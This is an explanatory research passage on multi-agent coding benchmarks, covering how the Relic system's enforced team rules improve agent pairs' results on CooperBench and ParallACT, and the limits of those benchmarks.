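Later work has improved considerably on CooperBench's original results. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents propose working rules after something has gone wrong, and the software enforces any rule the team adopts. For example, after repeated failures, a team might require a reviewer to check any change to shared code against current tests. The software then assigns the reviewer and checks for the required evidence.

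Pairs of agents using Relic solved 79% of CooperBench's tasks. Du and colleagues know of no better result for a system in which agents work as equals. They excluded 183 of the 652 tasks, which they found to be broken. If no agent could solve those tasks, CooperBench's original percentages were too low for both single agents and pairs, but the ratio between them stays the same.

A smaller comparison used the same model throughout, on 47 tasks. A single agent solved 26, pairs using Relic solved 28, and pairs using CooperBench's own setup did worse than the single agent. The difference between 26 and 28 means little, but pairs using Relic at least did no worse than one agent. Relic changes several things at once, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped.

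Du and colleagues did isolate the effect of enforcement in another experiment, where new teams inherited rules that earlier teams had developed. The teams' programs behaved correctly in 25% of test cases with no inherited rules, 35% when the teams could read the rules, and 41% when the software also enforced them. An agent can forget or misread a rule in its instructions or a promise in a message, but it can't as easily skip a check that the software runs.

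### How far the results reach

Both benchmarks deliberately use tasks that require coordination. They measure how well agents handle conflicts, not how often conflicts arise in ordinary work. ParallACT tests only pairs of agents, and CooperBench's trial with up to four was small.

The tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote may also make ParallACT look slightly too easy. Unaware Claude agents solved 21% of the contradictory tasks with a generated request and none of the 12 that people wrote, but 12 tasks are too few to be sure. A single agent still did about equally well on both kinds.

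Mediratta and colleagues didn't test any Claude model newer than Opus 4.8. Newer models may coordinate better, as results from Anthropic's game-building teams suggest. But the gap between one agent and two appeared in every combination of model and coding tool in ParallACT, including those that did best with one agent, so better coding ability alone is unlikely to close it.
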